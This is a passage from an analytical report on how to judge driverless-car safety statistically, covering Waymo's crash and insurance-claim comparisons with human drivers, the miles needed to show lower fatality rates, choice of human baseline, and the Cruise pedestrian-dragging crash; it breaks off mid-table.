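Austin is the only city where Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the difference as 4%, and the study's text gives it as 3%. The unrounded data give 3.6%. The difference hardly matters, because Waymo had only two crashes there in 555,000 miles. With one crash, its rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. The data are compatible with anything from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human baseline of 3.25.

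The San Francisco results are harder to explain because IIHS finds 35% fewer crashes there, while Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes. Much of the gap arises because the two figures count different outcomes. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data also show a reduction of about 75%.

The gaps in California's police files for damage-only crashes also make the all-crash comparison unfavourable to Waymo. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) gives this as a reason for no longer showing police-reported crashes on its main page, though it kept them in the downloads. The IIHS data support this explanation. Crashes with an injury or death make up 53% of the human total in the San Francisco area, 41% in Austin and 29% in Phoenix. With Austin's share, San Francisco's human rate would be about 3.1, and Waymo's rate would be 50% below it. With Phoenix's share, Waymo's rate would be 64% below the human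 rate, but that probably overcorrects, because Arizona's reporting threshold is lower.

The two studies also use very different human baselines for injury crashes, 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, where driving is easier than in the dense city where Waymo mostly operated. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure would still be about 4.6, so most of the difference must come from other factors, mainly geography.

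Waymo also reports a higher rate of injury crashes for its own cars in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles compared with 0.31 in the IIHS study. The periods differ, and IIHS left out minor injuries that people probably wouldn't have reported. The IIHS baseline therefore seems too low for the streets Waymo uses, while Waymo's baseline may be somewhat too high.

Chance and mileage data add more uncertainty. With only 25 crashes, the 35% reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 58%. The official estimate of human driving in the San Francisco area jumped from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, which lowered the human crash rate by a quarter. With the 2023 human rate, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 43%. Teoh and colleagues suspect that the jump came from an error or a change in state reporting, but they used the numbers after checking that doing so didn't change their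 overall conclusion.

A deliberately harsh test compares Waymo's full count of injury crashes with the lower IIHS baseline for all cities, which is not corrected for unreported crashes or for where Waymo drives. On this test, Waymo's rate is 55% lower than the human rate (0.67 against 1.49). The dispute over baselines is therefore about whether Waymo's cars have around half as many injury crashes as human drivers or less than a fifth as many.

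### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are a second kind of record. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims for Waymo's cars and for human drivers. Other people make these claims when they hold a driver responsible for injury or damage. The claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police. They also come closer to measuring responsibility than crash counts, which include cases where another driver hit a stationary Waymo.

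*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a study in which Waymo's cars led to nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. That is 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have had in the same areas, which implies about 75 and 25 human claims. An earlier version of the study, covering 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property claims and no injury claims.

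Waymo's fleet is new, while many people drive old cars, so part of the difference could come from the vehicles. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have features such as automatic emergency braking. The reductions were 86% for property damage and 90% for injury, so newer cars account for little of the gap. The police-data comparisons lack this control.

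The injury result still rests on two claims, where about 25 were expected. The true reduction could be anywhere from 71% to 99%, and the low end drops to about 64% against newer cars. The record is small because few crashes lead to a claim. Jang counts 648 Waymo crashes in federal reports over about 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million, compared with 0.43 claims per million in the Swiss Re data. That is roughly one claim for every 13 reported crashes, although the periods differ. Waymo employees helped write the Swiss Re study, so it adds a separate source of data, but its analysis is not fully independent.

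### Dawn, dusk and turning

Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding reported some less favourable results in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024). They matched crashes of automated vehicles with crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar circumstances. Automated driving did better in most situations, but its estimated odds of a crash were 5.25 times those of human driving at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times when turning.

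These are not rate ratios, because the study had no data on how many miles the vehicles drove at dusk or how many turns they made. Automated vehicles may have driven more at dusk than the human drivers in the sample. The study is also old for this field. By the end of 2023, Waymo had driven only about 10 million of its 271 million driverless miles.

Later data make a general weakness in turning less likely, at least for Waymo. Its intersection result is one of its best, and IIHS found 61% fewer crashes in which vehicles met at an angle. Neither category is the same as turning, but a car twice as dangerous in turns would be unlikely to do so well in both. The dawn and dusk result remains untested, because Teoh and colleagues combined dawn and dusk with daylight and Waymo publishes no comparison by time of day.

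### Other companies, faster roads and new cities

Nobody can calculate the other operators' crash rates because there is too little data on their mileage. In the IIHS sample, Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that a person might have reported. The researchers thought Cruise's car may have been the main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo. These percentages don't show which company's cars crashed more often.

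Tesla, which began a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, redacts the descriptions of crashes in its federal reports. Researchers can't tell a scraped kerb from a collision without them, so they can't repeat the IIHS method. Press comparisons that divide Tesla's crash count by an estimate of its mileage have the same problem. The resulting error can be large. Waymo's rate is 83% above the human rate when every reported contact counts, but 68% below it when the researchers use the descriptions to decide which contacts to count. Early Tesla trips also had an employee in the car to intervene, so they weren't driverless in the sense used for Waymo.

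Even for Waymo, the comparison covers only surface streets, because the company says its freeway mileage is still too limited for a separate result. In the IIHS study areas, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways, so the comparison leaves out a substantial part of driving.

The surface streets may not match well either. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's happened where the limit was above 45, compared with 20% of human drivers' crashes. This might mean that Waymo is especially good on fast roads, or that it rarely drove on them. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by speed limit, so they couldn't tell which.

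Past results may not carry over to new cities or new software. Jang points out that an insurer can't treat Waymo's 2023 and 2024 software as the same risk, yet Waymo's page combines all its driverless miles. In the IIHS data, the crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. The drop could reflect an improvement or chance, since there were only 16 crashes in 2023.

In January 2026, the transport writer David Zipper argued that it was still unclear whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's newest figures then covered 127 million miles (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025). The mileage has since more than doubled, and IIHS has published a comparison using its own method and human data. This later evidence settles the question for injury crashes on the streets where Waymo operates. The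 question remains open for freeways and for every other operator, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

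## How much experience is needed to compare rare failures?

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are enough to compare its rate of injury crashes with that of human drivers, but not its rate of deaths, because human drivers have so few fatal crashes per mile. Even a fleet that has never killed anyone has some risk of doing so. The rarer a failure is among people, the longer a system has to go without one before its record is good evidence that it fails less often than they do.

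### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate r per unit of exposure, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The probability that it gets through n units without failing is exp(−r × n). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

exp(−r × n) = 0.05, so r × n = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

A coding agent that completes 1,000 tasks without deleting anything important could therefore still have a true rate of 3 deletions per 1,000 tasks.

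*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to US road deaths. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. It would need 64 million miles at 50% confidence, a level carmakers sometimes use for components, and 422 million at 99%.

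Each death increases the mileage needed to support the same claim. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one death, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three, so a fleet with one death would need 435 million miles and a fleet with two would need 578 million.

### Miles needed to show an improvement

Showing that a fleet is better than people takes much longer if it is only slightly better. Kalra and Paddock use this formula:

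miles = r₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (r₀ − r₁))²

Here r₀ is the human rate and r₁ is the fleet's true rate. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, halving a small improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed.

The table gives their results for deaths. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year. Waymo's far larger fleet now drives about 200 million miles a year. It had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and added 100.6 million in the next six months.

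| Claim about the fleet's death rate | Miles needed | Years for 100 cars | Years at Waymo's 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 | 1.4 |
| Known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 | 44 |
| Lower, if truly 20% lower (50% chance of detection) | 5 billion | 225 | 25 |
| Lower, if truly 20% lower (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion | 500 | 56 |
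| Lower, if truly 5% lower (80% chance of detection) | 215 billion | 10,000 | 1,070 |

Large improvements are much easier to show. If a fleet's true death rate were a fifth of the human rate, 578 million miles of driving would give an 87% chance of showing that its rate is lower, according to an exact calculation. Waymo could reach that total in about a year and a half at its current pace.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives could not prove a car safe before its release. Waymo's mileage is consistent with that conclusion because most of it came from a commercial service, with the public already sharing the road with the cars while the evidence accumulated.

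### Fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They assumed that none had gone unreported, because a death would have attracted heavy media attention. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, more than five times the national death rate. A fleet with one fatal crash per 92 million miles, which matches the national death rate, would have had a 58% chance of driving those 50 million miles without one.

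The clean record ended within weeks, on January 19, 2025. A Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several cars stopped at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The other known case happened that September in Tempe, near Phoenix. According to a copy of Waymo's report to the federal regulator, *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The rider fell into the road. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that another car then hit the motorcycle and the rider died.

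Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its category for crashes involving serious injury or death contains three up to June 2026, and the city rates on its page imply one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. If these three include the two known fatal crashes, the total number of fatal crashes is two or three, unless Waymo is still waiting for a police report on another.

Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95% upper bound of 2.3. Three would be a rate of 1.1, with an upper bound of 2.9. Human drivers' rate on the same streets would have to be above 2.3 (for two crashes) or 2.9 (for three) to show that Waymo's rate is lower.

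In both known cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. It would be reasonable to count only the fatal crashes that a driverless car caused. If there were none, the upper bound would fall to 1.1 per 100 million miles. But the human baseline would then have to leave out drivers whom someone else hit, which would lower it too.

The crashes and the miles must also cover the same period and places. In August 2026, Dallas police said a car had hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Dallas isn't one of the five areas in Waymo's mileage total, and the total stops in June, so counting this death would inflate the rate.

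### Which human death rate to use

The national figure of 1.09 per 100 million miles counts deaths, while Waymo's record counts its cars' involvements in fatal crashes. If every fatal crash killed one person and involved two cars, the human rate would be 2.18 involvements per 100 million miles. Many fatal crashes involve only one vehicle, so the human involvement rate is probably between 1.09 and 2.18. Two fatal crashes would put Waymo 32% to 66% below the human rate, and three would put it between level and 49% below, but neither result would rule out chance.

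The national rate also covers rural highways, freeways, trucks and motorcycles. Motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. Kalra and Paddock included them because driverless cars might eventually replace all kinds of travel, but a robotaxi that replaces a car trip needs a baseline for cars. City streets have slower traffic than highways but more pedestrians, so a local baseline could be higher or lower than the national one. The human rate for serious injury or death is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, which suggests that local death rates could vary a lot too.

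The human baseline also changes over time. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles, so a fleet that beats an old human rate may not beat the current one.

Waymo has published human baselines for fatal crashes but doesn't yet compare its own record with them. Its combined human baseline for crashes causing serious injury or death is 21 per 100 million miles. Waymo's two fatal crashes would be significantly fewer than expected only if fatal crashes made up at least 11% of that baseline. If Waymo had three, the threshold would be 13%.

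### Why fewer injuries don't prove fewer deaths

Deaths are rare, so Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a mailing-list reply to the RAND report, suggested counting crashes instead. Bishop argued that a fleet with fewer crashes should also have fewer deaths, because driverless cars still have the seat belts and airbags that stop many crashes from becoming fatal. About a million miles without a crash would then be enough for the comparison. Thomas replied that this holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human driving.

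The fleet's crashes also have to be similar in kind to those of human drivers. Human drivers' crashes cause about 71 reported injuries for every death. A fleet with 80% fewer injuries would still kill as many people as human drivers do if it had five times as many deaths per injury. That seems unlikely for slow urban driving, but injury counts alone can't rule it out. For example, a software fault that caused rare crashes at full speed would barely affect the injury rate.

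Waymo's record shows the danger of extrapolating to rarer failures. If its 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death also applied to fatal crashes alone, the national range of 1.09 to 2.18 would imply 0.15 to 0.3 fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. The chance of two or more would be between 1% and 4%. Waymo may well have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers, but a 95% reduction looks doubtful.

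There are also reasons to expect a large reduction in fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, though not necessarily the cause. Software can't drive drunk, although drunk drivers can still hit the cars it controls. Waymo also simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but they can't reveal crashes that only software would cause, because the sample contained none.

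### Software updates

The 3/n rule assumes a constant failure rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Waymo defends combining the miles from all versions by noting that research on automatic emergency braking also pools different versions, and that splitting the data makes each result less certain. Both points are fair, but the pooled rate describes the fleet's record so far, and a passenger today wants to know the current version's failure rate.

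Discarding old miles leaves much less data. If a major update had arrived at the start of 2026, the new version would have driven only 100.6 million miles by the end of June. Even with no fatal crashes in that time, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be 3 per 100 million miles. If the update had arrived at the end of March, when the total stood at 220.6 million miles, the bound would be 5.9 per 100 million miles.

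Updates usually aim to improve safety, so ignoring all miles driven before an update is probably too strict. But an update can fail to fix the problem it targets. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The Machine Record reports that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the corrected software was on all its cars. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so crash rates would not have revealed this fault.

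Operating conditions change along with the software. By mid-2026, Waymo had started serving airports and merged its Bay Area service zones, so even an unchanged system would have faced new situations.

### Using evidence from before the road tests

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out what engineers know before a car reaches the road. Bayesian methods use that knowledge to set a prior, the starting probability that the system is safe, and update it as miles accumulate. Choosing the prior is difficult because it can largely determine the answer when failures are rare.

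*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method that reduces this problem. The assessor supplies one limited statement, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal, instead of a complete prior. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least support to the safety claim.

In the main example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than the human one. If no deaths occur on the road, the worst case is a 90% probability that the car only just meets the goal and a 10% probability that it is slightly worse than people. Those are odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the road evidence only has to multiply the odds by 2.1. This takes 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million.

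The saving comes entirely from the prior. With 10% prior confidence instead of 90%, the car would need 476 million miles, more than in the RAND calculation. With 50% it would need about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure, and with 95% it would need none.

So the prior needs good evidence. Zhao and colleagues would accept the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, as well as failure-free simulation. They also suggest verifying a simple backup system that stops the car safely without relying on machine learning. All of this is relevant, but it would need to be very strong to justify 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement. Even a perfect driver can be hit from behind at a red light. A fleet that met the goal would have had about a 1 in 2,300 chance of being in two or more fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage.

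A death also raises the required mileage much more under this method. After one death, the formula requires about 1.6 billion miles to show that the car is no worse than people, compared with 435 million under the ordinary method. This is because the worst-case prior after a death is one in which a good car would almost never kill anyone, which makes a single death strong evidence that the car is not good.

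The same approach can quantify how doubts about an update affect the miles required. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million for a new car with a strong prior because the 90% confidence in the design goal applies only to the old version, and carries over to the new version only if that version is no worse.

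### Failures per decision

alyssavance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes human drivers look far more reliable by counting decisions instead of miles. The US has about one road death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal failure in 10 billion decisions, or 99.99999999% reliability. (The post prints one nine too many.) The best image models reached about 99.9% on a simple test of reading handwritten digits, so the post concluded that AI was many orders of magnitude behind.

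The figure of 100 decisions per mile is a guess. At 10 per mile, people would fail once in a billion decisions, and at 1,000, once in 100 billion, with the same number of deaths. The choice doesn't affect a comparison with a driverless car as long as both sides use the same number of decisions per mile. But software that revised its plan ten times a second would make 1,440 decisions per mile at 25 miles per hour. With the same death rate per mile as people, it would appear 14 times as reliable per decision.

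Most driving decisions aren't matters of life and death, and a driver can correct most mistakes with another decision, as ArthurB pointed out in a comment on the post. A death therefore usually requires an error that nobody corrects in time, whereas a digit test counts every wrong answer. Comparing the two breaks the condition that failure must mean the same thing on both sides. Waymo's cars also use machine learning, and assuming 100 decisions per mile, they have been in about one fatal crash per 9 to 14 billion decisions. Individual models can make errors far more often than that if the rest of the system catches them.

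The post's estimate for offensive remarks by McDonald's workers is weaker still. It assumes that one incident a year makes the news and that this is 10% of the total. With 70 million customers a day, that gives one incident per 2.5 billion customers. But if only 1 in 10,000 incidents makes the news, the rate is one per 2.5 million. Nobody has measured the share of incidents that make the news, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

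Other commenters argued that much of this reliability comes from people's surroundings. Engineers have spent a century designing roads and cars around human mistakes, and surgery was much deadlier before better tools and training. This is a good objection to treating reliability as a natural human trait, but it matters less in deciding whether to replace a person with a machine. The commenter JBlack replied that if people are more reliable with the training and procedures they have, and an AI system can't use them, then people are still the safer choice.

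## Which people should the system be compared with, and is beating them enough?

The human crash rates in the driving studies cover all drivers, including those who are drunk, texting or half asleep. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) describes a driverless car that only matched this average as "somewhere between drunk and sober". A regulator could instead require the car to match a sober and attentive driver, a professional driver, or the "careful and competent" driver of British law.

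The average is a sensible baseline for predicting how many people a fleet will save or harm, because its passengers would otherwise travel with the drivers now on the road. Strictly, the comparison should be with the drivers the fleet replaces. Someone who takes a robotaxi home from a bar may have replaced a drunk driver or a sober taxi driver, with very different benefits. Goodall's objection is about what regulators should permit. Society puts up with some drunk driving but still prosecutes it, so he thinks it would be irresponsible to introduce a machine that crashes as often as an occasional lawbreaker.

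### Taking drunk and distracted drivers out of the baseline

In 2024, 39,254 people died on US roads, and 11,904 of them (30%) died in crashes involving a driver with at least 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood, according to NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026). Subtracting those deaths would lower the national rate from about 1.19 to 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles, but this overstates how much lower a sober baseline should be.

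The 11,904 deaths include people who died when a drunk driver hit a sober one. Driverless cars share the road with drunk drivers too, so the sober baseline should still count the sober driver in those crashes and leave out only the drunk one. Of the 55,620 drivers in fatal crashes that year, 11,367 (20%) were over the limit.

The other problem is exposure. Drunk drivers also drive miles without crashing, and those miles have to come out of the denominator:

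sober rate = overall rate × (1 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − share of miles driven drunk)

Excluding drivers over the alcohol limit lowers the baseline by 20% if they drive 1% of all miles, by 16% if they drive 5%, and by 12% if they drive 10%. If they drove 20% of the miles, the baseline wouldn't fall, because they would be no more likely per mile than anyone else to be in a fatal crash. NHTSA doesn't give their share of miles, but it is presumably small, so the true reduction is probably close to 20%. The reduction would be larger for a fleet that works mostly at night, when 31% of drivers in fatal crashes are over the limit, compared with 10% during the day.

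The need to remove miles as well as crashes is even clearer for distracted driving. Goodall used a study that filmed more than 3,500 volunteers over 30 million miles and included samples of ordinary driving. Drivers were distracted in 68% of the crashes, but also in 52% of the ordinary driving. Removing the distracted crashes alone would cut the crash rate by 68%, but removing the distracted miles as well would cut it by only about a third.

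A driver who was sober, rested, cautious and attentive would have had 13.5 crashes per million miles, 33% fewer than the 20.2 for all drivers. Sobriety alone would have lowered the rate only to 20.1. These figures include bumps that caused no damage, and people who agree to let researchers film them may drive drunk less often than others. Still, drunk driving seems to contribute a lot to deaths and very little to minor crashes.

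The stricter baseline changes little for Waymo. If the human rate of injury crashes were a third lower, Waymo's 82% reduction would become 73%. But a fleet with 20% fewer crashes than the average driver would have 20% more than Goodall's model driver, so the choice of comparison group could decide whether a regulator accepts that fleet.

### A simulated driver who always pays attention

No driver is always attentive, so nobody can count such a driver's crashes. Waymo built a computer model of one instead, called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". In Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, four Waymo employees compared the model with Waymo's software in simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona.

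In 39 cases, the software took the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In 20 of them, its ordinary driving avoided the crash without an emergency manoeuvre. In three, another vehicle hit it from behind and nothing would have helped. The test used the remaining 16, which required hard braking or swerving.

In each of the 16 cases, NIEON takes over from Waymo's software when the conflict begins, with the car at the same place and speed. Analysts mark when the first surprising sign appears and when the danger has become clear, and a statistical model uses the gap between the two to estimate how long an attentive person would take to respond. After that delay, NIEON brakes hard, either in a straight line or while swerving left or right.

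Waymo's software avoided 12 of the 16 crashes and NIEON avoided 10. The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON. A difference of two crashes is weak evidence, but in all six cases where NIEON crashed, the software either avoided the crash or had a less dangerous one. Each of the six involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path. The software did better mainly because it reacted earlier; in three of the six, NIEON hadn't started to brake or swerve before the impact.

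Waymo also uses NIEON as a pass mark for new software. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), engineers can make the test stricter by shortening the NIEON model's response time, which is roughly like choosing a better percentile of human drivers. Waymo (2022) reported that its software did as well as NIEON or better across its groups of test scenarios. The test is repeatable and can be run before release, but Waymo sets its difficulty.

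The main weakness of NIEON is that it inherits the car's speed, so if Waymo's software approaches a danger too fast, the simulated person does too. Scanlon and colleagues say that the model measures only what happens once a conflict has started. When Waymo announced the results, Safe Autonomy (2022), the blog of the engineer Philip Koopman, made the related point that avoiding crashes and avoiding needless mistakes are separate skills, and a safe driver needs both.

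In January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had slowed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School*, 2026). The Robot Report noted that the claim was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video. If the car and the simulated human braked equally hard, the whole difference would come from the car starting to brake a quarter of a second earlier.

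But a careful person might already have been driving more slowly. The crash happened in a school zone with a limit of 25 miles per hour, about 40 feet past the end of a zone with a limit of 15, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which gives no cause. Waymo's comparison may well be right about reaction time, but it can't show whether 17 miles per hour was a sensible speed beside a queue of cars dropping off children.

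In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, a newer model it developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD can also simulate how a competent driver anticipates and avoids trouble, so it could fill this gap. The announcement includes no results for Waymo's own cars.

### Professional drivers

In *Better Than Whom?* (2026), published in his newsletter Changing Lanes, Andrew Miller expresses some sympathy for holding robotaxis to the stricter standard of a professional driver. Robotaxis carry paying passengers, and people judge a bus driver who hits a child near a school more harshly than an ordinary motorist who does the same. Miller argues that a professional would have slowed down in Santa Monica before any child appeared.

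Miller worries mainly that nobody has written down how cautious a professional must be. Two good bus drivers may pass the same school at different speeds, and courts decide what was reasonable only after a crash, but a machine needs the rule in advance. If judges and regulators supply it afterwards, every crash will look like proof that the car should have been more careful, and companies may avoid busy streets. Miller suggests fixed rules for obvious cases, such as school zones during drop-off. In other cases, he suggests full disclosure after a crash and a commitment not to treat a bad outcome as automatic proof of fault. That seems workable, and for Santa Monica it would replace an argument about an imaginary driver with a check against a speed rule.

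Crash data for working drivers exist but are poor. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared driverless cars with Uber drivers on San Francisco streets. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the Uber drivers and Cruise had a higher one, though the samples were too small for firm conclusions. The Uber figures also came from 2020, when the pandemic had emptied many streets. Cruise had claimed 65% fewer collisions than human drivers based on its own ride-hail benchmark, but Chen and Shladover think the benchmark may count some crashes twice and uses the higher of two available rates.

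### The UK's "careful and competent" driver

British law already uses "careful and competent" to judge whether a person is driving safely, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

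The UK government published ten draft safety principles for automated vehicles on 17 June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026), and the consultation closed on 9 September (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The draft says automated vehicles must at least match a careful and competent driver. It treats this as a stricter standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

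The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much. The government rejected a standard above "careful and competent" because nobody had defined one, it would go beyond a planned international regulation, and it could delay vehicles that save lives.

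The phrase "careful and competent" is still vague. The draft describes it through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to the weather. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining it far more specifically, as a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. A British company and a Dutch one could therefore both say their cars drive like a careful and competent person and mean quite different things.

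The draft has no numerical target. British fleets are too small to show a statistically significant difference, some police forces have had trouble recording crashes, and crash rates only become available after the government approves a vehicle. The government instead assumes that a vehicle that behaves like a careful driver will be as safe as one. This is a reasonable start, but the assumption could fail if a vehicle behaves well in tests and then does something in traffic that no examiner thought to test. The Act therefore requires the government to report each year on how the vehicles actually perform.

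Under the draft, any human data used to show that a vehicle is safe should sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, undistracted and law-abiding. Ordinary police statistics don't meet that condition, so a company would have to estimate the crash rate of such drivers, much as Goodall did, or use a model like NIEON.

### The case for accepting any improvement

Positive risk balance is the criterion that a system should cause less total harm than the human activity it replaces. The argument for it is strong. Human drivers were involved in nearly all of the 39,254 US road deaths in 2024. If driverless cars with a 20% lower death rate replaced all human drivers, about 7,900 fewer people would die each year. Someone who rejects those cars because they still kill people has to explain why the larger number of deaths with human drivers is acceptable.

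Waiting for a better system can also do harm. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled different dates for introducing driverless cars. According to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), they found that introducing cars only somewhat safer than human drivers would save more lives over thirty years than waiting for a 75% or 90% improvement.

Suppose a system could take over a tenth of US driving, where human drivers would cause about 4,000 deaths a year. A version that is 10% safer than people would save 400 lives a year. If a version that is 90% safer will be ready in ten years whether or not the first is used, waiting for it would mean 4,000 more deaths. Using the first version might also make the better one arrive sooner, because engineers learn from real traffic.

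The calculation holds only if early crashes don't delay the better version. That version would save 3,600 lives a year, so a public backlash that kept it off the road for a little over a year would cancel the gain from starting early. Even people who care only about the number of deaths therefore have a reason to care how the public reacts to individual crashes.

### Koopman's objection

Koopman accepts that driverless cars should reduce total harm. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, he calls this reduction, known as positive risk balance, "table stakes", meaning a minimum requirement. He thinks a car can meet it and still be unacceptable.

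Risk can shift from one group to another even when total deaths fall. Of the 11,904 people who died in crashes involving drunk drivers in 2024, 7,247 were the drunk drivers themselves. A fleet that prevented all of those deaths but killed 7,000 sober pedestrians would still lower the total. Few people would call that an improvement, so total deaths can't be the only test. An overall rate doesn't reveal such a shift, so it is something to check for every fleet. Waymo's record shows none so far, since its injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists are also far below the human baseline. The British draft addresses this concern with a principle against disproportionate increases in risk for any group.

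Negligent driving also matters, whatever a system's average crash rate. A person who drives past a stopped school bus, as Waymo's cars did, breaks the law even if no child is crossing and they have a good crash record.

Koopman's last argument predicts that people who read about a serious crash will ask whether they would have avoided it, and will give the company almost no credit for crashes that didn't happen. Surveys that Goodall reviewed partly support this. In one, 81% of participants rated themselves safer than the median driver, and the typical participant wanted a driverless car to be safer still. In another, from Tianjin, half the respondents would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles from human drivers but only 0.028 from automated vehicles. The Tianjin researchers quoted US crash rates at about a quarter of their real level, which may have lowered both answers but wouldn't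 obviously explain the gap between them.

The prediction is a weaker guide to what regulators should allow than the other two arguments. Koopman expects hindsight bias, and a rule based on what overconfident drivers believe about themselves would block cars that save lives. He also thinks clear proof of a tenfold or hundredfold reduction in deaths might make people more forgiving.

### The Cruise crash

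On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi ran over the pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over to the kerb, dragging the person about 20 feet. Koopman divides the robotaxi's conduct into five steps and compares each with what a person might have done:

| What the robotaxi did | What a person might have done |
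|---|---|
| Accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, expecting the way to be clear in time | The human driver alongside made the same mistake |
| Did not respond when the neighbouring car hit the pedestrian | Someone not watching the next lane might not have responded either |
| Hit the pedestrian at nearly full speed | Even an alert person would have reacted too late to stop |
| Did not call the emergency services | A person in shock might have left this to a passer-by |
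| Drove on with the pedestrian underneath | A reasonable person would have stayed where they were |

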